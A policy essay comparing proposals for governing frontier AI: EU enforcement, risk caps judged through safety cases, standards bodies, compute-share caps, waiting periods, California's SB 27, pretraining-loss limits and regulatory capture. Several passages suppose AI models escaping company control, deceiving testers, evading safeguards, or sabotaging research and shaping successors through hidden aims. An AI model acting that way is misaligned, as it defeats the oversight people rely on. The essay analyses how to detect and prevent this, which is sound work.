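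Europe also has stronger powers to check companies than California does. Since August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, get access to models for testing and require a company to reduce a risk. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The office had previously held technical discussions with providers about their safety practices. Its formal requests in August marked a firmer approach, according to Mätzler, who represents providers in Europe. The office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

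These powers require staff. The evaluation unit had 36 people just before its powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation from the think tank Pour Demain that the office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. A small team can still investigate a handful of leading developers, but it will depend heavily on what those developers choose to measure and record.

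### A limit on risk, with outside assessors

The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, has proposed a single maximum level of risk, which neither California nor Europe sets. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) offers four options for slowing the development of dangerous AI. The first three would pause progress or restrict how companies use their compute and their models. In the fourth, the government sets a maximum level of risk and a group of outside assessors judges whether each company stays below it. One example in the paper is a rule that companies must incur less than a 1% risk per month of an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction.

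Assessors could base their judgment on a safety case, a structured argument that a particular system is safe enough. Operators in fields such as nuclear power and aviation already write these for regulators to review. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) suggests that AI developers could do the same. A company might claim, for instance, that its model could not escape the company's control, and support the claim with tests of what the model can do, evidence that its monitoring would catch an attempt, and an account of how the tests and monitoring could fail. Reviewers could challenge each step. Unlike a safety framework, which describes how a company manages risk in general, a safety case has to show that the method has worked for one system.

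Detailed rules would directly limit the risk that people worry about. A company could train a larger model if it had strong evidence of safety, and would have to hold back even a small one if it did not. Lifland and colleagues add that companies would have a reason to agree on safer training methods, even ones that were ten times less efficient, because each company would lower its own assessed risk. More capable AI developed in this way could also help with safety research.

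In principle, a risk limit also answers MIRI's objection that a regulator cannot require safety measures that do not exist yet. The limit would bar a company from building a superintelligence it could not show to be safe, whatever measures it had taken. MIRI's treaty would forbid that superintelligence too, but it would also ban safe models that the limit would allow.

Assessors would have to estimate the percentage without a record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a monthly rate, so two competent assessors' estimates for the same model could differ by a factor of ten. A 1% monthly limit would also allow a risk of about 11% over a year (1 − 0.99^12), which is more than the 10% that some proponents of a cap consider enough to justify a halt. A government that took the idea seriously would probably want a much lower limit, and assessors would find it even harder to tell whether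 a company had met it.

Lifland and colleagues call a well-run version their best guess at the ideal system, but say it needs more preparation than their other options. They also warn that subjective assessments make it "less robust to government malice and/or incompetence". An official could pressure assessors to pass a favored company or fail one that had criticized the government, and outsiders would struggle to prove it. An incompetent regulator might accept weak safety cases because they were long and technical. A FLOP count can also be manipulated, but someone else can at least repeat the calculation. Lifland and colleagues came up with the proposal in less than a week of brainstorming and present it as tentative.

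### Regulating companies rather than models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies based on how much they spend each year on AI research and development, or on compute, rather than regulate models based on how much compute went into them. Once a company's spending passed the threshold, the law would cover its activities as a whole. They estimate that only five to ten American firms work at the frontier, and point out that US law already regulates financial firms and insurers this way because their products change too quickly to regulate one at a time.

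A company-based law can address dangers that are not tied to a particular model, such as a developer discovering a training method that would be dangerous in the wrong hands, or an employee sabotaging the developer's safety systems. The law would also apply to a large developer's small models, so it would have covered o1-mini. Regulators would not have to decide exactly which calculations count toward a training run, though they would need to decide which spending counts as AI research.

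A spending threshold would miss a small company that builds something dangerous on a modest budget. A compute threshold might miss it as well, but the two thresholds would miss different developers. Lawmakers can use both, as AB 1 would. Transformer defends compute thresholds because spending is less closely related to a model's performance than compute is.

Ball and Ramakrishnan mainly want regulation to help the public and government learn about the risks before clearly dangerous abilities appear. Their structure ties the rules to the organizations that have the knowledge and money and are developing the next model. They leave open what covered companies should have to do. The structure could support anything from light reporting to strict controls, so it does not settle how much risk lawmakers should accept.

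### Hassabis's standards body

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on 14 July 2026, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis proposed giving the technical work to a new American standards body. He modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that regulates stockbrokers. The industry funds FINRA, and a federal agency supervises it. The new body's board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. AI companies would probably provide most of its money, since it would need to hire leading researchers and pay for large-scale tests.

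The body would choose a set of benchmarks, and any model that scored high enough would count as "Frontier-class", whatever its size or country of origin. Other models would be exempt. At first, developers would volunteer their frontier models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, companies could deploy a frontier model in the United States only after it passed. Testers would look for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and for signs that a model deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards.

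The body would update the tests perhaps every quarter. It would first develop them with the companies and later create its own, which it would keep secret so that the companies could not train models to pass them. This is a practical way to address the shortage of expertise in government, because the body could use the companies' knowledge while it built up its own. Hassabis also says the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the situation became serious enough. So even this industry-funded plan leaves room for a binding limit, although he does not specify what would trigger one.

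Benchmarks would catch a capable small model that a compute threshold misses. But Heim and Koessler reject capability tests as a first filter because the tests come too late. The review in Hassabis's plan, 30 days before release, can keep a model off the market, but by then the company will have trained the model and may have used it internally for months or had its parameters stolen.

Independence from industry is another difficulty. The Council on Foreign Relations article compares companies that fund their own evaluators to the banks and other issuers that paid credit-rating agencies to rate their securities before the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA's rules require public members of its board to outnumber industry representatives, but even public members can have conflicts of interest. The article recommends that only funding from outside the industry be used to define what counts as safe,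 while companies pay for shared testing equipment. It also recommends guaranteeing evaluators access to models, since an evaluator who needs a company's permission can examine only what the company chooses to show.

OpenAI's Sam Altman called the proposal "thoughtful", and Elon Musk thought it a good starting point, according to Fortune (2026). David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, preferred it to direct government regulation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agrees with Hassabis that the most capable models need testing. But he wants the government to have the final decision immediately, through a federal agency that could block a model's release, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) explains.

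Hassabis told Axios that he hoped to have the body running before the end of 2026 (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). The Trump administration circulated a draft executive order to create a similar organization, but the effort stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that under a separate order, the government asks companies to show it powerful new models before releasing them.

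## The case for limiting something other than training size

Some people who want a firm numerical limit on AI think the size of a training run is the wrong thing to limit. Companies also improve their models by running many smaller experiments to find better methods, and they increasingly use AI agents to write the code and do the research. A training-run cap does not restrict the agents, because they use inference compute, and it restricts an experiment only if that experiment exceeds the cap. Under a cap of 10^26 FLOP, a company with enough chips could do a hundred runs of 10^25 FLOP and use what it learned in the next model it trained under the cap.

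Most of the detailed alternatives come from the AI Futures Project, the group that also proposed the limit on risk. In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow automated AI development. Lifland and colleagues published their proposals about a week later. OpenAI has since suggested limiting how well a model predicts text.

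| Limit | What it restricts | What a company could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum share for research | The part of a company's compute that goes to research and development | Train a model of any size within that share |
| Minimum share for customers or safety work | The compute left over for everything else | Spend the remainder as it likes |
| Waiting period | Use of a new model for AI research | Train the model and sell access to it immediately |
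| Limit on pretraining loss | How well a model may predict text before post-training | Use any amount of compute, and improve the model through post-training |

### A maximum share for research

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, AI Futures Project, 2026) proposes a cap on the share of its compute that a company can use to make AI more capable. Each company would log every job on its chips and sort the jobs using AI classifiers and human reviewers. It would convert the hours of different chips into a common unit, such as H100-equivalent hours, and publish the totals. An independent auditor would check them.

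In an illustrative example, the change cuts the share of a company's compute used for capabilities research from 64% to 19%. The share for serving customers rises from 19% to 51%, and the share for other research, such as safety, rises from 4% to 11%. The rest then goes to monitoring for misuse or sits idle.

The cap would cover training, experiments, the production of training data and any agents that help with these, so a company would gain nothing by splitting one large run into many small ones or by moving its effort from pretraining to post-training.

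A cap on the share of a company's computing power that goes to research does not limit the size of any one model. A company with a million H100 chips can perform about 1.3 × 10^28 FLOP in a year. A 15% cap would leave it 1.9 × 10^27 for research, enough for a single run almost twice the size that Aguirre's cap would allow. The company could also raise its allowance by buying more chips, although for every chip it added to research it would have to put nearly six to other uses. The cap is meant to slow research so that governments and safety researchers have longer to prepare, and it would do little to reassure someone who thinks one sufficiently large run could be fatal.

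Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. Their estimate assumes audited accounts and a broad definition of capabilities research, and it comes from a group that expects the explosion soon. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, gives even odds that AI will outperform the best human AI researchers by May 2027, and several colleagues have median dates later that year. If full automation of research is much further off, a cap starting in January 2027 would slow an earlier stage of development, and we could infer little about its effect from the one-year figure.

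Larsen and Dean published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and they say they are not very confident in any particular detail. They also think a year would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover. They want governments to use that year to set up something more durable, such as MIRI's treaty.

### Minimum shares for customers and safety

A government could get a similar result by setting minimums for other uses of compute. In August, Lifland and colleagues suggested that companies use at least 70% of their compute to serve customers and at least 25% for safety work, which would leave at most 5% for everything else. Requiring companies to use all of their compute to serve customers would amount to a pause.

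They picked these figures as examples and would have the government adjust them as it learned how fast AI was improving. The government could measure progress with an index that combines many tests, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, ideally with some private tests that companies could not prepare for.

Auditors can enforce a minimum share of compute for customers by asking the company to show that it spent the compute on people outside it, who have usually paid for the service and left a record. To enforce a cap on research, they must find all the research, including any that the company has mislabeled. Companies would also have a reason to comply with a minimum, since customers bring in revenue.

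Safety work is harder to recognize. Lifland and colleagues would require companies to publish all the code and results from the compute set aside for it, with limited exceptions, which would avoid the need to define it. A company that used its safety allowance to find a better training method would be giving the method to its competitors. This removes much of the temptation to cheat and makes flagrant cheating easy to spot. It would not stop a company from publishing a discovery that made everyone's models more capable, and someone would have to decide what qualifies for an exception. Researchers who find a reliable way around a model's safeguards, for example, should probably not publish it.

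### A waiting period before AI does AI research

A waiting period targets the feedback loop that worries many of these authors, in which a better model does better research and so produces the next model sooner. Lifland and colleagues suggested in August that companies wait some months, perhaps nine, after a model finishes training before using it for AI research. With a nine-month wait, the agents doing research in October 2027 would be no better than the best model that had finished training by January. The wait would also delay when a model with hidden aims could sabotage research or shape its successor to share those aims.

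The effect of a waiting period depends on how much of the research AI already does. When people do most of it, being denied the newest model slows them somewhat. Once AI does all of it, the waiting period sets a minimum time between one generation of AI researchers and the next. In their analysis of SB 27, Lifland and colleagues therefore see a waiting period as a good complement to a research cap, which has a strong effect immediately.

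Anthropic is trying a much shorter version voluntarily. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Two weeks will not slow research much, but the trial may show whether a company can keep a new model out of that work while using it for other things.

### California's SB 27

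SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would put both a research cap and a waiting period into law. State Senator Josh Becker introduced it on 7 December 2026. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and two advocacy groups, Encode AI and the Secure AI Project, are promoting it as sponsors. The AI Futures Project has advised the Secure AI Project on the bill and is still talking with it, so the most detailed public analysis, by Lifland and colleagues, comes from people who helped with the bill and want it to pass. They mostly criticize the bill for not being strict enough.

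The bill's two main limits apply to a "very large frontier developer", meaning a company that has trained at least one model with more than 10^25 FLOP and has spent more than $1 billion in the past 12 months on frontier research and development, including compute and staff pay. Becker said this would cover the five fastest-moving labs, which he did not name, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). The 10^25 figure again only helps determine which companies are covered and does not cap the size of a training run.

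From 1 April 2027, these companies could use no more than a set percentage of their compute for frontier research and development, including training, experimenting and running AI agents. They would also have to wait for a set period after the last change to a frontier model's parameters before using the model to automate such research. During that time they could train and evaluate the model, serve it to customers or use it for safety and security. Further post-training would restart the waiting period.

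The bill's effect depends on the percentage and the length of the wait, and the bill leaves both blank. A cap of 60% might change very little at a company like the one in Larsen and Dean's example, while a cap of 15% would force it to redirect about half of its total compute.

Companies would also publish monthly reports on how they divide their compute among risk mitigation, research and customers, as Newsweek describes. The reports would cover what the models can do and include surveys of how much AI speeds up employees' work.

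From July 2027, the Governor's Office of Emergency Services could limit the rate of AI progress in other ways or set a minimum share of compute for safety. Focal News reports that the office would review the cap and waiting period every quarter. Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* adds that the office would first have to make regulatory findings and consider less burdensome options.

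Mowshowitz endorses the bill but says he would not have a year earlier, because he would have worried that the state would apply it badly or too aggressively. He now thinks the danger is close enough to justify that risk.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would give the federal government a comparable power. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), the government could require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, so even if Congress passed the draft in early 2027, they would begin more than a year after SB 27's cap. The draft has one Republican backer.

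### What the bill's supporters would change

Lifland and colleagues object mainly that SB 27 exempts models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. They think training methods are probably improving so fast that a new model just under that threshold could outperform the larger models old enough to have cleared the bill's waiting period of several months. A company could then do its research with a series of these smaller new models and largely avoid the waiting period. If the same approach also got around the research cap, the bill would achieve even less.

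This problem is more serious if progress is faster. At the older estimate of a threefold improvement each year, a new model trained with 10^25 FLOP would match a nine-month-old model trained with 2.3 × 10^25. That is less than the largest Llama 3.1 model used in 2024, so the exemption would hardly matter. Lifland and colleagues evidently expect much faster progress, and they recommend removing or revising the exemption.

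Another weakness is that the bill measures computing power in operations but lets each developer choose how to count them. Suppose a company divides its chips equally between research and customers, but uses the newest ones, which perform twice as many operations per hour, to serve customers. Research then uses half the chips but only a third of the operations. A developer could choose the counting method and the assignment of chips that made its research share look smallest, and developers with a wide mix of chips would have the most room to do this.

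Independent checks of the monthly reports would begin only on 1 October 2028, 18 months after the cap. Until then, the regulator would have no power to audit the companies itself. This order is odd because the law's central limit depends on each company's description of its own work. Violations could bring fines of up to $1 million a day or a percentage of global revenue, whichever is greater, but the bill leaves that percentage blank too. Only the attorney general could enforce the law.

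Companies could also get around the definition of who is covered. Only spending on models above 10^25 FLOP counts toward the $1 billion threshold, so a company might shift enough work to smaller models to stay below it. A startup could use a large developer's newest model for AI research without waiting, and the startup's compute would not count toward that developer's cap. The developer might then obtain the results, for example by buying the startup.

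Lifland and colleagues worry that even without these gaps, the bill would do too little and come too late. An April 2027 start would be very fast for a legislature, but they forecast the danger for the same year. They think SB 27 might, "quite optimistically", gain a year or so. That is about the same as the estimate for Larsen and Dean's 15% cap, which would start three months earlier and have proper audits.

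### A limit on pretraining loss

OpenAI's proposal limits something closer to a model's ability than training size is. Pretraining is the main stage of training, before post-training, and its loss is the model's average error when it predicts text it has not seen. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If the token that actually comes next was assigned probability p, the error is −ln p, which shrinks toward zero as p approaches 1. Loss can also be expressed as perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time.

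In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that developers should use perplexity to compare models and inform shared safety standards. He proposes "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", in a passage quoted at length in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026). Developers would commit not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough to meet a concrete milestone, such as a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. Pachocki expects transformative new abilities as the logarithm of perplexity on OpenAI's test reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, though he does not know what they will be.

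Unlike a fixed FLOP cap, a limit on pretraining loss does not weaken as pretraining methods improve. If a company learns to train the same model with a third of the compute, that model still reaches the limit, so regulators would not have to keep lowering it as they would a FLOP cap. This matters more when progress is quick, and OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026).

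The measure needs adjusting before anyone can compare companies. Davidmanheim, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, points out that Anthropic's models break text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. Each token is then easier to predict, so a comparison per token would put an Anthropic model closer to any limit than an equally good OpenAI model. Three OpenAI employees replied that the company was not making a specific proposal and that the adjustment was not hard. Dividing the total error by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove much of the difference.

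Companies could also manipulate the perplexity measurement. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a hypothetical, very capable model that never produces the letter Z. The model gives zero probability to any text containing that letter, so its perplexity on ordinary text is infinite and it complies with any limit. An auditor would notice this, but might miss subtler versions. Companies might also have legitimate reasons to change what a model learns to predict, for example by training it to predict several tokens at once instead of only the next one. It could be unclear whether such a change was cheating.

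The larger gap in a loss limit is that it does not restrict post-training. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's pretraining barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and that nearly all of its progress in that time came from post-training and reasoning models. A loss limit set just beyond GPT-4's level would have allowed most of that progress.

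Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, studied reasoning models whose parameters are public. Among models whose underlying pretrained versions had the same perplexity, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose about 52% as fast as they did at the frontier of such models, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. If that held elsewhere, a loss limit could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would hold for the leading companies, especially if a limit pushed them to put all their effort into post-training, in which case it would probably slow them less.

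Larsen and colleagues think post-training alone may be enough to turn an existing pretrained model into a superhuman AI researcher. They also warn that companies would keep discovering better pretraining methods that the limit prevented them from using. If someone stole those methods, or one company broke the agreement, progress could quickly return to nearly where it would have been without the limit. The other limits have a similar problem, since a company under a research cap can move its chips back to research, and a company under a waiting period has a stronger model on hand.

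Larsen and colleagues would still welcome a loss limit, as long as a reasonable third party judged compliance, but Pachocki doesn't name one. Larsen and colleagues would prefer to restrict research on pretraining methods as well, which raises the same difficulty MIRI faces in deciding which research to ban.

The milestone for lifting the limit may be harder to define than the limit. Zach Stein-Perlman, a co-author of the SB 27 analysis, commented under Davidmanheim's post that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume. He prefers compute caps, then waiting periods.

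### What someone would have to define

Of the alternatives to limiting training size, a loss limit sacrifices the least simplicity. Once developers agree on a secret test text and a unit, anyone with access to the model can repeat the calculation, and an auditor needs judgment mainly to detect manipulation.

Setting the end date of a waiting period is easier than defining what the period forbids. SB 27 would forbid companies to use the output of a model still in its waiting period to "materially improve" frontier architectures or training processes. If an engineer used the model to repair software that handles customers' requests, and the repair also made training experiments run faster, someone would have to decide whether the improvement was material. Lifland and colleagues consider the bill's definition good but somewhat vague, and think it may need to be more specific before anyone can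 enforce it.

A research cap requires that kind of decision about every job on a company's chips. Larsen and Dean admit they cannot precisely define capabilities research. They would count any work that makes AI more capable, even if it also makes AI safer. Teaching a model to follow instructions more reliably would presumably count, since it makes the model both more useful and easier to control. This broad definition makes it harder to pass off capabilities research as safety work, but it also forces some real safety research to share a small allowance with capabilities research.

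A cap on shares also needs a definition of the total. If idle chips count toward it, a company can increase its research allowance by owning chips it does not use. Under SB 27, the Office of Emergency Services could correct such a rule, and it could also change the cap every quarter. Companies would then have a reason to press for a looser cap each quarter, and the office would depend largely on their reports to judge whether that was justified.

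## Do rules written with industry protect incumbents?

Rules written with industry can help established firms in three ways. Complying may cost a small company nearly as much as a large one, officials may depend on companies for the facts they need, and companies may lobby for rules that hurt their rivals. The evidence on AI so far suggests that companies have mostly used their influence to weaken rules, which leaves the public less protected but does not keep competitors out. A cap on training runs would avoid some of these problems, but it could leave incumbents with models that nobody else is allowed to match.

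A policy that helps a large company is regulatory capture only if it goes against the public interest and industry influence caused it, according to *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024). A law that happens to suit Google therefore isn't capture if Google's influence had nothing to do with it, and neither is lobbying that fails.

### Compliance costs that do not grow with the company

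Suppose a set of rules costs each AI developer $5 million a year for outside testing, lawyers and a compliance team. A company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.05% of its revenue on compliance, while a startup with $20 million would spend 25%. The startup may give up or sell itself to the larger company, even if nobody who wrote the rules wanted that.

The best evidence of this effect comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a European Union privacy law that took effect in May 2018 and applies to companies of almost any size. *Privacy and Market Concentration*, by Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, tracked the outside technology suppliers used by more than 27,000 leading websites, such as advertising and analytics services. A week after the law took effect, the sites used 15% fewer suppliers for visitors from the EU. The sites were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers,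 so concentration among suppliers rose by 17%, and Google and Facebook gained share. Most of the change had faded by the end of 2018, but it lasted in advertising, which regulators were watching most closely.

In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janssen, Kesler and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. They found that GDPR drove out about a third of available apps and that the number of new apps fell by half. Some of the apps that disappeared may have been misusing personal data, which the law aimed to stop. But the drop in new apps suggests that the law also discouraged developers who had done nothing wrong.

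These effects come from cost, and neither study shows regulatory capture. Large technology companies lobbied against much of the GDPR, and some gained market share from it anyway. So an AI law that favors OpenAI or Google would not by itself show that they wanted or shaped it.

AI laws also differ from the GDPR because most of them exempt smaller companies or require less of them. California's SB 53 reserves its heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue. If those duties cost $5 million a year, they would take less than 1% of a covered company's revenue. A developer that crosses only the compute threshold has to publish facts such as a model's release date, the languages it supports and restrictions on its use. It can put these in the model documentation that developers commonly publish anyway. It also has to report serious incidents, which a startup should be able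 to afford.

Revenue is an imperfect measure of what a company can afford. An AI startup can raise billions of dollars from investors before it sells anything, and it would still count as small under SB 53. AB 1's spending threshold would cover such a startup.

### Officials who rely on companies for facts

The economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole showed in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991) how a company can benefit from knowing more than the government. In their model, Congress regulates a company but can't see its true costs, so Congress relies on an agency to learn them. If the agency finds that the costs are low and reports this, Congress can set terms that leave the company with less profit. If the agency keeps quiet, the company keeps the extra profit, so it has a reason to reward the agency's silence, perhaps with a job offer rather than a bribe.

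Call the company's gain from silence R. Officials usually value a favor at less than it costs the company, so let k be the fraction of that cost that it is worth to them. Congress can make honesty the better choice by giving officials a reward, s, for reporting what they find, as long as

s ≥ k × R.

Suppose an annual safety test would cost an AI company $2 million, but lawmakers would drop the test if they believed it cost $20 million. An official who knows the real cost and says nothing saves the company $2 million a year. If k is one half, the official needs a reward of at least $1 million a year to prefer reporting the real cost. Governments rarely pay rewards that large. Laffont and Tirole's other remedy is to write rules that reduce what companies gain from an official's silence, even if those rules are less efficient in other ways.

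Their model also implies that a company has more influence when it benefits from the government's ignorance, because an agency can hide evidence more easily than it can invent it. A company that wants officials to overlook a danger is therefore in a stronger position than one that needs them to prove something.

None of this requires dishonesty, as *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes. Officials who know they lack expertise turn to those who have it, and in AI those are mostly the dominant companies, according to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026).

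To find out whether this is happening in AI, Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts in January and February 2024. The experts were mainly in the United States and included current and former congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks. None worked for a company developing general-purpose AI. In 15 of the interviews, experts named agenda-setting as an important way for companies to influence policy, by shaping which problems officials discuss and which solutions they consider. Thirteen named direct advocacy such as private meetings, ten named influence over academics, and nine named companies' control over what information they release.

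A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies prefer to argue about technical details because they know more about them than anyone in government. Detailed rules are especially exposed to this problem, since every definition and test gives companies another chance to use that advantage. But most of the experts interviewed did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. Interviews can show what well-placed people believe about industry influence, but not how much a law would have differed without that influence. No general-purpose AI rules were being enforced at the time in the United States, Britain or the European Union, so the experts were mostly judging a process that had not yet produced results.

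*Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, looks for similar behavior in news coverage of major international AI events and finds 27 established patterns of corporate capture. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* compares the methods to those of tobacco, drug and oil companies. News articles are good evidence that companies try to influence policy, but weaker evidence of how often they succeed.

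*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) gives a more mixed picture. It analyzed 2,664 public comments on 40 US federal proposals and requests for information related to AI, using a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, and sorted the commenters by type. Businesses cited less evidence than other commenters in comments of the same length, the opposite of what we would expect if companies were overwhelming officials with technical material. Universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and legal sources.

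Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that public comments alone let companies capture regulators through information. This fits the interviews, in which only one expert mentioned companies flooding officials with more information than they could assess. But the comment study left out supplementary reports attached to comments, where a company might put much of its technical material. It also couldn't cover private meetings and did not measure whether the comments changed any rules.

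Industry has far more private access to policymakers than other groups do. Wei and colleagues cite a finding that companies and their trade groups hired 85% of the lobbyists who worked on AI in Washington in 2023. An expert they interviewed said that 77% of senior European Commission members' registered meetings on AI that year were with industry. Companies also had their own workshops on the European code of practice, though they did not get everything they wanted in the code.

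### What companies have lobbied for

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries often seek regulation because the government can do things for them that they can't do themselves, such as keep new firms out of the market. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let any new major airline start since the board was created in 1938. Passengers had little reason to campaign against this because each lost only a little, while each existing airline gained a lot.

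An AI company might try the same thing by supporting a license that only a company with a large safety team could get. Most public accusations of regulatory capture in AI are of this kind, but only three of the 17 interviews Wei and colleagues conducted touched on using policy to affect competition. Two of those three experts doubted that it mattered. One said that AI companies weren't trying to use regulation to keep competitors out because they had yet to succeed commercially. That argument is much weaker now that the leading companies sell their models on a large scale. The second thought that rules made little difference when a training run costs a billion dollars, because few competitors could pay for one.

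A former congressional staffer said a large company might want the law to require what it already does, so that it avoids new costs while its competitors have to catch up. SB 53 could work this way because several leading developers had safety frameworks before the law required them. But each developer writes its own framework, so a newcomer does not have to copy Anthropic's or Google's.

Most of the experts worried that rules would be too weak or that there would be none. One described industry attempts to raise the compute threshold in the EU AI Act so that fewer models would count as advanced, and to broaden the exemption for open-source models. Smaller companies lobby too. Cédric O, a former government official and co-founder of the French startup Mistral, lobbied for a provision that would have exempted the company from some of the act's requirements.

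California's SB 53 is the clearest case of opposition changing an AI law. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the State Assembly privacy committee's analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025, lists changes that had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns." The table shows some of these changes and the developers they helped.

| Change to SB 53 | Who benefited |
|---|---|
| Dropped independent audits, which would have begun in 2030 | Large developers |
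| Cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million | Large developers |
| Replaced public disclosure of risks from internal use with confidential summaries to the state | Large developers |
| Limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm | All frontier developers |
| Raised the revenue line for large developers from $100 million to $500 million | Developers between the two figures |
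| Removed the attorney general's power to change which developers the law covers | Developers that a later change might have added |

These changes weakened duties and did not exclude any company. The higher revenue threshold is the opposite of what Stigler's theory would predict, because it spared mid-sized companies and left the burden on their biggest rivals. Duties costing $5 million a year could have taken up to 5% of a covered company's revenue under the original threshold, compared with at most 1% under the higher one.

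However, removing the attorney general's power could eventually hurt small developers. As computing gets cheaper, more companies will be able to afford a training run of 10^26 FLOP, and only the legislature can now raise that compute threshold. For now, the revenue threshold protects most of these companies from the heavier duties.

Weaker rules can still count as capture under Wei and colleagues' definition if they harm the public. The limit on which incidents developers must report looks like the most damaging change. It appears to be why SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face. AB 1 would undo that change, and its state-assigned evaluators would do much of what the audits would have done.

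*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the law's weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. Opponents included the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, and other business groups, such as TechNet, opposed the bill unless it was amended. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection does not match each change to the group that asked for it. Anthropic supported the bill, so the leading AI companies were not united.

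AI companies have divided again over a Massachusetts proposal that would require large developers to hire independent evaluators every four months to assess catastrophic risks. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic is at odds with Google and OpenAI over the proposal. Divisions like this make it harder for incumbents to shape rules in their common interest, although one company may still get a rule that suits it.

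*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* warns that AI also threatens the interests of incumbents outside the AI industry, including lawyers, media companies, universities and the healthcare industry, all of which might press a central AI regulator to protect them. Hospitals, for example, could ask for safety tests that would also delay medical products that compete with their services. The more subjects a regulator's rules cover, the more groups have a reason to lobby it.

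### The dispute over Anthropic's bill

David Sacks, the venture capitalist who used to advise President Trump on AI, has repeatedly accused Anthropic of seeking rules that would hurt its competitors. In October 2025 he said the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering," as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. He also said it was mainly responsible for a wave of state regulation that was damaging startups.

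Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called the criticism "perplexing," according to The Decoder. He said that Anthropic had supported SB 53 because federal progress was slow, and argued that simple national standards could protect smaller firms. His argument is plausible because a startup may find one federal law cheaper to follow than several different state laws, provided the federal law is no more demanding. The LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman also defended Anthropic, though he disclosed that his investment firm had put money into it, according to Fortune (2025). Sacks has an interest too, since he made much of his fortune by investing in technology companies, according to Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI*.

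In July 2026 Sacks turned to open models, whose parameters anyone can download. *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026) describes a podcast in which he objected to efforts to label Chinese open models as products of intellectual property theft. He said that American startups such as Cursor had built on one of these models, and that Anthropic "doesn't want to have the competition." Restrictions on open models would hurt startups that rely on them and could help companies that sell closed ones. But a company could also favor restrictions for safety reasons, because open models are easier to misuse, so we can't infer its motive from the effect on competition.

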